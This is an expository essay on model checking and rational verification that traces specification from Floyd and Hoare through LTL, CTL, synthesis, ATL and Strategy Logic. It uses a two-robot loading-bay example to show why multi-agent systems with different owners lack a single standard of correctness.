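# The single standard of correctness in model checking, and why multi-agent systems lack one

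## What model checking decides, and the few ideas needed from game theory

Model checking is a technique for deciding whether a system meets a specification. The system is represented as a finite graph of states and the moves between them. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". An algorithm searches the graph to check whether the formula is true of it. If it is not, most tools also return a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks the specification. Engineers use the method mostly on hardware designs, but also on communication protocols and other software with a finite-state model.

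In classical model checking, the system's designer chooses the specification. In a multi-agent system, the components act for different owners who may want different things, so it is less obvious whose specification should count. Researchers in rational verification study such systems by combining the formulas of model checking with an idea of rational choice from game theory.

### A system with four states

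Two robots in a warehouse share a loading bay that has room for one of them. At each tick of a clock the system is in one of four states:

| State | Situation | True in this state | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | The bay is empty and both robots are outside | (nothing) | s0, s1, s2, s3 |
| s1 | Robot 1 is in the bay | in1 | s0 |
| s2 | Robot 2 is in the bay | in2 | s0 |
| s3 | The robots have collided in the doorway | crash | s3 |

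The system starts in s0. From there both robots may stay out, one of them may drive in, or both may try at the same time and collide. A robot in the bay leaves at the next tick, but a collision is permanent.

The table describes a Kripke structure, the standard mathematical model in model checking. It consists of a finite set S of states, a transition relation R that links each state to its possible successors, and a labelling that specifies which atomic propositions (here in1, in2 and crash) are true in each state. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives the definition in this form. It requires R to be total, meaning that every state has at least one successor, which is why s3 has an arrow back to itself.

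A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in s0 and follows R at every step. If the robots take turns, the run is s0, s1, s0, s2, s0, s1, s0, s2 and so on. If both stay out forever, it is s0, s0, s0, …, and if they collide at the first attempt, it is s0, s3, s3, s3, … The notation ⟦P⟧ stands for the set of all runs the system P can produce. R records which moves are possible, but not the reasons for them.

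### Formulas about runs and formulas about states

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single run. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought this kind of logic into program verification, adapting a tense logic from the work of the philosophers Rescher and Urquhart. His version had only the operators F and G. A further report, which Pnueli wrote with a co-author, added the operator for "next", and the version now in general use has four. Take a run ρ and a position k on it, counting from 0. Then:

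- X ψ ("next") is true at k if ψ is true at k + 1.
- F ψ ("eventually") is true at k if ψ is true at some position j ≥ k.
- G ψ ("always") is true at k if ψ is true at every position j ≥ k.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until") is true at k if ψ₂ is true at some position j ≥ k and ψ₁ is true at every position from k up to, but not including, j.

A run ρ satisfies φ, written ρ ⊨ φ, if φ is true at position 0. Since j may equal k, the present counts as part of the future, a convention Pnueli adopted explicitly. The operators F and G are redundant, since F ψ is equivalent to true U ψ and G ψ to ¬F¬ψ.

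On the run where the robots take turns, X in1 is true because robot 1 is in the bay at position 1. G ¬crash is also true, and so is G F in2, which means that robot 2 gets into the bay infinitely often. The formula (¬in2) U in1 is true because robot 2 stays out of the bay until robot 1 enters. All four formulas are false on the run s0, s3, s3, … The last is false there even though robot 2 stays out of the bay, because "until" requires its right-hand side to become true at some point, and in1 never does.

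A formula of computation tree logic (CTL) is true or false at a state, depending on the runs that branch out from it. Every temporal operator in CTL follows a path quantifier, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). EF p is true at a state if some path from it leads to a state where p holds, AF p if every path from it does, and AG p if p holds at every state on every path from it. In the loading bay, EF in1 is true at s0, but AF in1 is false because both robots might stay out for ever.

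### The verification question

Let ⟦φ⟧ be the set of all infinite sequences of states that satisfy the LTL formula φ, whether or not the system can produce them. The system P meets the specification φ when

⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧,

that is, when every run the program can produce is a run that φ allows. This formulation is nearly as old as temporal logic in computer science. In an appendix to his 1977 paper Pnueli built a finite automaton for the executions of a system and a second description for the sequences on which a formula is true, and asked whether the one set lies inside the other. He noted that an algorithm can always settle the question when the system has finitely many states.

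Two kinds of property are the most common. A reachability property is the claim that some run reaches a state of a given kind, and an invariance property is the claim that a condition holds in every state of every run. "The robots can collide" is a reachability property, written EF crash in CTL. We can check this by searching from s0 for a state labelled crash. Its immediate successor s3 has that label, so the claim is true, and the path s0, s3 proves it.

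"The robots never collide" is an invariance property, written G ¬crash in LTL or AG ¬crash in CTL. Pnueli's definition suggests evaluating it by checking whether ¬crash holds in every accessible state, meaning the start state and any state that can be reached from it by a chain of transitions. All four states of the loading bay are accessible, and ¬crash fails in s3, so the claim is false.

Now suppose we add a lock that lets only one robot through the doorway at a time. This deletes the transition from s0 to s3 in the model, leaving s0, s1 and s2 as the accessible states. "The robots can collide" is now false and "the robots never collide" is true.

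The two answers had to change together because "bad is reachable" is the negation of "not-bad is invariant". Clarke and colleagues define AG f as an abbreviation for ¬EF ¬f. If some reachable state is bad, a finite path leads to it. Every state has a successor, so that path extends to an infinite run on which "always not-bad" fails. Conversely, any run on which "always not-bad" fails must contain a bad state, and that state is reachable. A single search of the graph therefore answers both questions. When a formula AG f is false, the checker that Clarke and colleagues built gives a counterexample by producing a path to a state where f does not hold.

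Some properties worth specifying are of neither kind. For example, "Robot 1 eventually gets into the bay", written F in1, fails even with the lock in place. No finite run is enough to establish the failure, because robot 1 might still drive in later, so the counterexample has to be an infinite run, such as staying in s0 forever. Pnueli's test for such properties is to delete every state where the desired thing happens and check whether an infinite path from the start remains. Here the loop at s0 provides one.

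A verifier may object that this counterexample is unrealistic. A classical remedy is fairness, which restricts the check to fair paths, on which certain conditions recur infinitely often. Clarke and colleagues used it when they checked a 251-state version of the Alternating Bit Protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel. Their specification, which required among other things that every message sent should arrive, was false at first because on some infinite paths the channel loses or garbles a message each time the sender retransmits it. When they changed A and E to quantify only over fair paths, the specification came out true. So even in the classical theory, a verifier sometimes excludes runs that the graph permits before checking whether φ holds on the rest.

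### "Some run" and "every run"

Some papers define model checking as deciding whether all runs of the system satisfy φ, which is the inclusion above, and others as deciding whether at least one run does. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016), which combines model checking with game theory, uses both definitions. It introduces verification as ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧ and a few pages later defines model checking as deciding whether the system could in principle exhibit the behaviour φ.

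Either form can be turned into the other by negation. Every run satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so all runs satisfy φ if and only if no run satisfies ¬φ. A tool that answers the "some run" question can therefore check whether φ holds on every run if we give it ¬φ and reverse its answer. For example, to check that a collision is impossible, we ask whether some run satisfies F crash. If the answer is "no", a collision is impossible.

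Both the formula and the answer have to be negated. In the loading bay without the lock, some run satisfies G ¬crash (the one where the robots take turns) and some other run does not. A "yes" to the "some run" question about G ¬crash therefore means only that the robots can avoid a collision, not that they will.

Removing runs from a system cannot falsify the claim that every run satisfies φ, and may make it true. It can falsify the claim that some run satisfies φ, because the runs that satisfy φ may be the ones removed. In the lock example, removing the colliding runs made an invariance claim true and a reachability claim false.

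CTL can also mix the quantifiers inside one formula. AG EF in1 is true when robot 1 can still get into the bay, whatever has happened so far. With the lock in place, this is true at s0. No LTL formula expresses this property. If we also delete the transition from s0 to s1, the system keeps only some of its old runs, so any LTL formula that held on all of them before still holds. But robot 1 can now never enter the bay, so AG EF in1 is false.

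### What checking costs

The first model checkers worked with branching-time formulas of this sort. Clarke and Emerson share the credit for the method with Queille and Sifakis. Clarke and Emerson's paper, *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982), came from a 1981 workshop. Queille and Sifakis independently developed a system that automatically checks finite-state programs against temporal formulas, which they published in 1982. Before model checking, people had to prove by hand that a concurrent program met a temporal specification, which Clarke and colleagues describe as tedious and requiring ingenuity.

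The algorithm for CTL labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts and working up to the whole formula. For example, to check ¬EF crash, the claim that a collision is impossible, the algorithm first labels s3 with crash. It then works backwards along the arrows and adds the label EF crash to every state from which a path leads to s3. These are s3 itself, then s0, then s1 and s2, which both lead to s0. Finally, it adds the label ¬EF crash to any state that lacks the label EF crash. Every state has the label EF crash, so the claim fails at s0.

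Each stage passes over the graph once, and there is one stage for each operator and operand in the formula. The total time is therefore O(|K|·|φ|), where |K| is the number of states plus the number of transitions and |φ| is the length of the formula. The loading bay has four states and seven transitions. Written in full, ¬EF crash is ¬E[true U crash], which has length 4, so the work is some constant times 44. Clarke and colleagues reported in 1986 that their program could check systems of several hundred states in seconds.

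Model checking is harder for LTL, where it is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. Few computer scientists expect a polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem. The "some run" and "every run" versions are equally hard, because an algorithm can reverse its answer without using more memory.

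However, the difficulty comes mostly from the formula, and formulas tend to be short. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, showed how to turn any temporal formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the computations that satisfy it. To check φ, one builds the automaton for ¬φ, lets it read the states of K as the system moves, and searches the combined graph for a run that the automaton accepts. Any such run is a counterexample, and if there is none, the system satisfies φ. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the procedure takes time O(|K|·2^|φ|). A formula of length 10 contributes a factor of about a thousand, and one of length 20 about a million. Wooldridge and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible for small specifications.

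Both bounds are linear in |K|, but |K| is often very large. The graph covers the whole system, so its size can grow with the product of the sizes of the components. Twenty components with four states each have up to 4²⁰ combined states, or about 1.1 trillion. Much of the later work on model checking consists of ways to avoid building that graph explicitly.

### Agents, strategies and Nash equilibrium

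So far the robots have had no reason to do one thing rather than another. An agent is a component that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, and its principal is the person or organisation that owns it and gives it the goal. Suppose that two haulage companies own the two robots, and that each company wants its own robot to get into the bay at some point. Wooldridge and colleagues write the goal of agent i as a temporal formula γi, so here γ1 = F in1 and γ2 = F in2. An agent prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that does not, and is indifferent between two runs that both satisfy it or both fail to. (Finer preferences are possible, for example a list of formulas in order of importance.)

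The graph already includes the robots' choices. In s0, each robot can enter or stay out, and the two choices together determine the next state: s0 if both stay out, s1 or s2 if only one enters, depending on which, and s3 if both enter. In the other states, the robots have no choices to make.

A strategy is a rule that fixes an agent's next action after every possible history. It may depend on the whole history, not only the current state, so a robot can enter the bay the first time it finds it empty and stay out the next time. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent. If the strategies involve no chance, a profile σ produces exactly one run, ρ(σ).

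A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile σ in which no agent does better by changing its own strategy alone. That is, for every agent i and every alternative strategy σi′, agent i likes the run ρ(σ) at least as much as the run that results from replacing σi with σi′ and keeping every other strategy the same. When a run either satisfies an agent's goal or does not, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no agent whose goal is false could make it true by switching alone, since an agent whose goal is already true cannot do better. Game theorists call a definition of rational play a solution concept, and Nash equilibrium is the most widely used of several.

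To get a game small enough to solve by hand, give each robot just two strategies. "Early" means entering on the first tick at which the bay is empty and staying out from then on. "Late" means staying out on the first such tick, entering on the second, and staying out from then on. The four profiles produce these runs:

| | Robot 2 early | Robot 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 early | s0, s3, s3, … (neither goal true) | s0, s1, s0, s2, s0, s0, … (both goals true) |
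| Robot 1 late | s0, s2, s0, s1, s0, s0, … (both goals true) | s0, s0, s3, s3, … (neither goal true) |

If both robots play early, they collide at once and both goals are false. Robot 1 could switch to late, let robot 2 go first and then take its own turn, which makes γ1 true, so this profile is not an equilibrium. The same holds if both play late, since either robot gains by switching to early. In the other two profiles both goals are true, so neither robot can gain by switching and both profiles are Nash equilibria. These results still hold when the robots can use all their other strategies, because extra options cannot improve on a goal that is already true and do not remove a switch that was already profitable. But the other strategies also create further profiles, and the table does not show which of those are equilibria.

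The game has two equilibria, and nothing in the definition selects one of them. A game can also have none. Suppose the owner of robot 2 wants to wreck the bay, so that γ2 = F crash, while γ1 stays as it was. The robots collide if they make the same choice, in which case robot 1 would rather switch, and they avoid a collision if they make different choices, in which case robot 2 would rather switch, so none of the four profiles is an equilibrium. The full set of strategies does contain an equilibrium, in which robot 1 never enters and robot 2 enters whenever the bay is empty. Robot 1 cannot enter without colliding and robot 2 cannot cause a collision on its own, so neither gains by switching, although both goals are false on the run they produce.

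## The designer's specification as the only standard, 1967 to the 1980s

Model checking inherited the idea of a specification from earlier work on proving programs correct by hand. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, credits the discovery of this method to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1949 about checking a large routine. The method took its lasting form in the late 1960s. From then on, a program was correct only with respect to a condition that someone had written down. Early researchers defined the form of this condition precisely but paid little attention to who writes it.

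### What a program had to be correct with respect to

*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) represents a program as a flowchart and attaches a proposition, called a tag, to every arrow. To verify the program, one proves for each command that if the tag on the arrow entering it is true, the tag on the arrow by which control leaves will be true. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed that if the tag at the program's entrance is true, the tag at its exit will be true if the program reaches it.

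One of his examples is a program that adds the numbers a₁, …, aₙ. It has a counter i that starts at 1 and a total S that starts at 0. While i ≤ n, the program adds aᵢ to S and increases i by 1. The tag in the loop is that S is the sum of the first i − 1 numbers and that i is at most n + 1. The loop ends when i exceeds n, so at the exit i = n + 1 and S is the sum of all n numbers.

The proof establishes the final values of both i and S, but Floyd remarked that the value of i is presumably of no interest, while S is the desired result. Filliâtre's *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* rewrites the example for a modern verification tool and lists only the sum as something the program must ensure. The flowchart doesn't show which result matters, so someone has to know what the program is for. Floyd expected the programmer to write the tags.

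Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) applied Floyd's method to program texts. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is now usually called the postcondition. He wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it "accomplishes the intentions of its ...". A paragraph later, he describes a programmer testing a program and modifying it if the results do not match "his intentions", meaning the programmer's. Hoare does not comment on this change from user to programmer, and it makes no difference which of them writes R as long as they want the same thing.

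Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) extended the method to programs in which several processes run at once. It divided the properties to prove into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "the robots never collide" is a safety property and "robot 1 eventually gets into the bay" is a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do. Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* described liveness as eventually reaching "some desirable state". Both descriptions presuppose a person who allows or desires things, without mentioning one.

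Pnueli wanted a notion of correctness that also fits programs that never finish, such as operating systems, which have no final state to compare with a postcondition. He proposed that such a system is correct if it eventually grants every request it receives. Many of the requests come from user programs, and Pnueli counted these as external stimuli. A user program is then part of the input, and its owner's wishes enter the specification only as requests for the system to grant.

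These authors assumed, without arguing for it, that the specification should come from a single party. Wooldridge and colleagues later stated this assumption when they described φ as the behaviours that "the designer judges to be acceptable". The party whose specification alone decides whether a system is correct can be called the *privileged specifier*, although the term does not come from this literature.

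### Three powers of the privileged specifier

A privileged specifier can choose φ, say which component is at fault when φ fails, and change any component to repair the failure. These powers are separate, although whoever has one usually has all three. The early papers discuss all of them.

The power to choose φ matters because the same program can be correct under one specification and wrong under another. Hoare's main example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. He proved that when the program ends, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, but the theorem still holds because it concerns only executions that end. The program is wrong if φ requires an answer for every input, but correct if φ has the precondition y > 0.

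According to Lamport, no proof can check this choice. A proof can show that a program has a stated property, but not that a program with that property does what people wanted. He wrote that the satisfaction of the user's desires "can never be formally proved".

The choice of conditions also decides which piece of code is at fault. Suppose a second piece of code runs after Floyd's loop and reads the number aᵢ. The loop leaves i at n + 1, past the end of the list, so the combined program fails. Under Hoare's rule of composition, two pieces of code fit together if the condition proved at the end of the first is the precondition of the second. If the designer wrote "i = n + 1" between the two pieces, the loop is correct and the second piece is wrong to read aᵢ. If the designer wrote "1 ≤ i ≤ n", the loop is wrong. Floyd's counterexamples depend on the designer's choice in the same way. A counterexample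 is a single command for which the tag on the way in is true and the tag on the way out is false, so other tags on the same flowchart can put it at a different command.

As for repair, Hoare noted that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. He also considered programs that depend on how a particular machine handles a sum larger than the largest integer it can represent. One machine may give no result, another may return the largest integer, and a third may start again from 0. A programmer whose proof relies on the third behaviour can either rewrite the program to run on any machine or keep it and add the behaviour to its preconditions. So a repair can change either the program or φ, and the programmer needs nobody's consent for either.

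This is reasonable for a program, a chip or a protocol with one owner. The owner bears the loss if the system fails, so the owner has a good claim to decide what counts as failure. Assigning fault only means choosing which part to edit, and the owner may as well choose the part that is easiest to change. Replacing a component does not harm it. The authority also comes with a duty, since *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) describes writing correct programs as the programmers' responsibility.

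The designer of the Alternating Bit Protocol writes the code for both the sender and the receiver, but does not control the channel between them. Clarke and colleagues therefore had to assume that the channel does not lose or garble messages forever. Similarly, each haulage company in the loading bay cannot reprogram the other company's robot. But unlike the channel, that robot has an owner, who may disagree about what counts as a failure.

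### Components with specifications of their own

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified each process in a network by its own pair of assertions, analogous to a precondition and a postcondition. In methods of this kind, now known as assume-guarantee reasoning, a component's specification consists of an assumption about the components around it and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. One may therefore object that classical verification never depended on a single specification.

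An example of Lamport's shows how this works. A producer puts messages into a buffer that has room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. Let n be the number of messages in the buffer, which starts empty. The designer wants the producer never to add to a full buffer and the consumer never to take from an empty one, so φ is G (0 ≤ n ≤ b). We can give the two components these specifications:

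| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The consumer never increases n | It adds a message only when n < b, and never decreases n |
| Consumer | The producer never decreases n | It removes a message only when n > 0, and never increases n |

The producer checks that there is room and then adds one message. The consumer may act between these steps, so the producer needs to assume that the consumer cannot increase n. Under that assumption, if n < b when the producer checks, there is still room when it adds the message. The same argument works for the consumer, with the directions reversed.

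Each assumption follows from the other component's guarantee, and induction on the steps of the run keeps the argument from being circular. If both guarantees have held so far, both assumptions have held too, so whichever component moves next also keeps its guarantee. Only the producer raises n, never above b, and only the consumer lowers it, never below 0, so φ holds on every run.

Lamport's own proof is similar. He gets n ≤ b from the producer's assertions and 0 ≤ n from the consumer's, and he checks separately that no step of one process can make an assertion about the other false. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) describe their method as combining the component processes' specifications to obtain the network's specification.

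The example has two local specifications, but the same designer wrote both so that together they imply φ. They must also be jointly satisfiable, because contradictory guarantees imply every formula, including φ. If two guarantees conflict, the designer can rewrite one.

Goals that come from different owners need not fit together like this. Suppose one company owns the producer, another owns the consumer, and the second pays the first a fee for every message in the buffer. The first company wants the buffer to fill up and stay full, so γ1 = F G (n = b). The second wants it to become empty and stay empty, so γ2 = F G (n = 0). Each goal is satisfiable on its own. For example, if the consumer stops taking messages, the producer can fill the buffer and leave it full. But no run satisfies both goals, since n cannot stay at both b and 0. If we check the system against γ1 ∧ γ2, the check fails whatever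 code the two companies write. The system may still satisfy φ on every run, even though neither company asked for φ.

Different owners can have compatible goals. In the loading bay, F in1 and F in2 are both true if the robots take turns, but the two goals do not rule out a collision. On the run s0, s1, s0, s2, s0, s3, s3, … both robots enter the bay once and then collide on their next attempt. A designer who wanted G ¬crash would have given the robots local specifications that exclude this run, but the haulage companies had no reason to.

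The objection is correct that a specification can belong to a component, and such a specification can even settle disputes between firms. If a supplier delivers a producer that adds messages to a full buffer, the supplier has broken its guarantee, no matter who owns the consumer. But this works because the firms have accepted a common contract whose terms are compatible. Classical verification can use any number of formulas, provided that someone has the authority to make them compatible.

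### Stakeholders who disagree

Even a system with one owner affects many people, who seldom agree about what it should do. One could therefore argue that no system ever really had a single φ, and that multi-agent systems are no different in this respect.

Pnueli's operating system has this problem. He imagined two users, A and B, who compete for a resource, and suggested as a fairness property that if A asks first, A gets the resource before B does. Neither user has to like this rule. A may want to come first every time, and so may B. Write waitA for "A is waiting for the resource" and getA for "A receives it". Then A wants

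G (waitA → ((¬getB) U getA)),

and B wants the same formula with the letters exchanged. If the resource serves one user at a time, the two formulas cannot both be true of a run on which A and B are ever waiting together, because each requires its own user to go first.

Somebody has to choose a rule before a system can be verified. A scheduler that serves users in order of arrival satisfies Pnueli's rule but violates A's rule on any run where A asks while B is already waiting. A model checker can establish both facts, but not which rule the operating system should follow.

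People can also settle a disagreement by leaving the point open. Hoare recommended this for programming languages, which different manufacturers implement on different hardware. If a language standard fixed what happens when a sum is too large, some machines could not implement the language efficiently. He proposed that the standard contain axioms that hold on every machine, plus supplementary axioms from which each manufacturer chooses. A proof that uses only the universal axioms is valid on every machine, and a proof that needs a supplementary axiom must list it as a precondition. Programmers therefore know exactly what each proof has to show, even though implementations differ.

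Software engineers call this kind of work requirements engineering, and in principle it comes before verification. In practice the two may alternate, because a check can reveal an unnoticed conflict. If we give a model checker the conjunction of A's formula and B's, it can return a run on which both users are waiting. We then change the requirements and check again, giving the checker one φ each time. In the classical setting, someone has the authority to settle the disagreement, at least for the purpose of the check.

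The user who loses the argument may not accept the result. In Pnueli's model, the operating system controls the resource and users can only request it, but they can choose when to do so. If the rule is order of arrival, B's owner can program B to request the resource long before B needs it, and so stay ahead of A. The operating system still satisfies φ, which covers every possible pattern of requests. Neither φ nor the model represents the owner's reason for producing this pattern rather than another.

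## From components that choose to components with goals, 1989 to 2014

### A system against its environment

Users of Pnueli's operating system may send requests in any pattern, and φ has to hold for every pattern. Model checking decides whether a finished program achieves this. In synthesis, an algorithm receives only φ and has to construct a program that satisfies it, or report that none exists.

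Alonzo Church posed this problem in 1962 for digital circuits, which receive an input and produce an output at each tick. The specification relates the infinite sequence of inputs to the infinite sequence of outputs. Church wrote specifications in monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of positions in a sequence. Algorithms for the problem translate the formula into an automaton. This step is nonelementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the automaton's size in terms of the formula's length.

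Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, posed the problem for LTL. The system controls some of the variables in φ and the environment controls the rest. In each round both choose values for their variables, and the infinite sequence of rounds is a run. Write σ for a strategy of the system and τ for a strategy of the environment. The system has to satisfy φ whatever the environment does, so the question is whether

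∃σ ∀τ : ρ(σ, τ) ⊨ φ.

If the answer is "yes", φ is realizable. Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only one run on which φ is true. Suppose the environment controls r ("request") and the system controls g ("grant"). The formula G (r → X g) is realizable, since the system can grant one tick after every request. G (g ↔ X r) is satisfiable but not realizable, because the system would have to predict whether a request will arrive at the next tick. In *Synthesis of Designs*, Pnueli (2006) gave the need for clairvoyance as a reason a consistent specification can be unrealizable. He credited Rosner with the 1988 claim that a synthesized system should meet its specification even in an adversarial environment.

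The condition describes a two-player game in which the system's goal is φ and the environment's goal is in effect ¬φ. The actual environment may have no goal, as with the weather, but the condition covers every τ, including the one an adversary would choose.

Nash equilibrium adds little to such a game, because knowing who can win is enough to determine whether φ is true on the equilibrium runs. If the players move in turn, one of them always has a winning strategy. When the system has a strategy that ensures φ, φ is true on every equilibrium run, since otherwise the system would gain by switching to that strategy. Likewise, when the environment has a strategy that ensures ¬φ, φ is false on every equilibrium run.

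LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the formula and p is a polynomial. For n = 5, 2^n is 32 and 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion. LTL synthesis provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but no one has proved the same of LTL model checking.

Pnueli and Rosner also found that synthesis can become undecidable when the system consists of several processes that each see only part of what happens. The processes all work towards the same φ, so the difficulty comes from their limited information, not from conflicting goals.

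### The car in the garage

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) defends assuming a hostile environment for some systems. A hospital lift must eventually reach floor i after someone presses the button for it, even if a mischievous child keeps pressing button 1. A hydroelectric dam should release water before the level gets high, because after that it could not prevent a flood if it rained, and its operators should not rely on a drought.

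Brice's example on the other side is a self-driving car. The car must not cause anyone's death and, if it can meet that condition, should drive from A to B in a reasonable time. If all the other drivers in the world may be conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage, which meets the more important requirement but not the other.

The same happens in the loading bay if robot 1 is the system, robot 2 is its environment and φ is G ¬crash. Whenever robot 1 drives into the doorway, robot 2 might drive in at the same tick, so robot 1 can ensure G ¬crash only by staying outside forever. But the company that owns robot 2 wants F in2, and a collision on robot 2's first attempt would make that goal false.

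A designer can try to avoid this by assuming something about the environment, as Clarke and colleagues did when they ruled out a channel that fails forever. Suppose the designer wants robot 1 to get into the bay as long as robot 2 avoids collisions, and writes G ¬crash → F in1. Robot 1 can ensure that this formula is true by driving in at the first tick. If robot 2 stays out, F in1 is true. If robot 2 also drives in, the robots collide, which makes the assumption false and the implication true.

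The designer could avoid this trick by making an assumption about robot 2 alone, such as that it stays out on the first tick, but would then be guessing how another company's robot behaves without considering what that company wants. Most drivers want to survive the trip, and a worst-case model could misrepresent that goal. This matters less for the dam, because rain has no goal to misrepresent.

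*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) therefore weakens the requirement. The system has to enforce φ only in executions where the agents in its environment act rationally in pursuit of their own objectives. Rational synthesis, studied since 2010, constructs systems for such environments. The paper mentions fair-exchange protocols and the planning of self-driving cars among human drivers as promising applications.

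### Environments that remove options

Kupferman and Vardi applied the idea of an arbitrary environment to the verification of finished systems. In their method, module checking, the system determines the next move in some states of the graph, and the environment determines it in the others. An environment may rule out some of the moves available to it. *Module Checking Revisited* requires the specification to hold for the behaviour that results from each possible environment.

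Suppose the specification of a cash machine is AG EF deposit, which means that the machine can always reach a state in which it takes a deposit. An ordinary model checker finds a path to such a state from every state in the graph and reports that the formula is true. But if customers only withdraw money, the machine never takes a deposit. The formula is false in that environment, so the machine fails the module check.

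*Module checking* shows that the new method gives the same answers as model checking for linear-time formulas. An environment can only remove runs, and removing runs cannot falsify an LTL formula that held on all of them. Removing runs can falsify a branching-time formula such as AG EF deposit, just as deleting a transition made AG EF in1 false in the loading bay. Customers can now restrict the machine's options, but the model does not include their reasons for preferring withdrawals, and the designer still supplies φ.

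### What a coalition can ensure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, treats all components alike. Its formulas describe a concurrent game structure, a Kripke structure in which the next state depends on the actions all the agents choose. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if the agents in the coalition A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applies to a single temporal operator, as each path quantifier does in CTL. In the larger logic ATL\*, ψ can be any LTL formula.

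Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, give the example ⟨⟨{α, β}⟩⟩ G ¬fail, which means that processes α and β can together keep a system out of a failure state whatever a third process does. Path quantifiers alone cannot express this, because they can only describe whether all the processes together could avoid the failure.

The loading bay is a concurrent game structure in which each robot's actions are to enter or to stay out. The following formulas have these values at s0:

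| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩ G ¬crash | true | Robot 1 can stay outside forever |
| ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩ F in1 | false | Robot 2 can drive in whenever the bay is empty |
| ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩ (F in1 ∧ F in2) | true | The robots can take turns |
| ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩ F crash | false | Robot 2 can stay outside forever |
| ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩ F crash | true | Both robots can drive in at once |

The synthesis question can also be written as a formula of this kind, ⟨⟨{system}⟩⟩φ. An ATL\* formula can combine many such questions, and the model-checking problem for ATL\* is still 2EXPTIME-complete, as LTL synthesis is.

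The last row means that the robots can collide if both of them try to. This is true whether the two haulage companies want a collision or want to avoid one, since the structure records the robots' actions and no goals. A user who wants to know whether the robots will collide has to add the companies' goals and a definition of rational choice. If that definition is Nash equilibrium, ATL\* is too weak, because testing for an equilibrium requires changing one agent's strategy while the others keep theirs, and a new coalition operator in ATL\* discards the strategies chosen before it.

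### Strategies as variables

Strategy Logic removes this obstacle by using variables for strategies. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced the first version in 2007 for two players who move in turn. In that version an agent could not change its strategy during play without forcing the other agent to change too. The version by Mogavero and colleagues covers any number of agents acting at the same time. It adds three constructs to LTL: "there is a strategy x", "for every strategy x", and the binding (a, x), which means that agent a plays x. Mogavero and colleagues write the two quantifiers with double brackets, but ∃x and ∀x are easier to read. Their example about the failure state becomes

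∃x ∃y ∀z (α, x)(β, y)(γ, z) G ¬fail.

The order of the quantifiers matters because a strategy can depend on those quantified before it. In ∃x ∀z ∃y, process β could choose its strategy y based on the third process's strategy z. Two agents can also share a strategy, as in (α, x)(β, x).

A later binding for an agent replaces the earlier one and leaves the other agents' bindings as they were. This makes it possible to state that a Nash equilibrium exists. For n agents with LTL goals ψ1, …, ψn, Mogavero and colleagues quantify over one strategy per agent, bind each strategy to its agent, and then require for every i that

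(∃y (αi, y) ψi) → ψi.

If agent i could satisfy its goal by switching to some strategy y, its goal must already be true. With the goals of the two haulage companies, the whole formula is

∃x ∃y (1, x)(2, y) [((∃z (1, z) F in1) → F in1) ∧ ((∃z (2, z) F in2) → F in2)].

The formula is true at s0. For example, if x is "early" and y is "late", both robots get into the bay and both implications hold. To check whether every equilibrium run satisfies φ, we replace ∃x ∃y with ∀x ∀y, and replace the bracketed part, which we call ψNE, with ψNE → φ.

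Both goals appear in the formula but not in the model. If the owner of robot 2 decides to wreck the bay, the model stays the same and the user has to replace F in2 with F crash in two places in the formula. The user also has to write out the definition of equilibrium. In *Reasoning about Equilibria in Game-Like Concurrent Systems*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2014) criticised ATL and Strategy Logic on these grounds, arguing that both deal primarily with players' choices and their effects, and have no direct mechanism for reasoning about agents who act rationally in pursuit of goals. The formula above shows that Strategy Logic has an indirect mechanism, at least in the version by Mogavero and colleagues.

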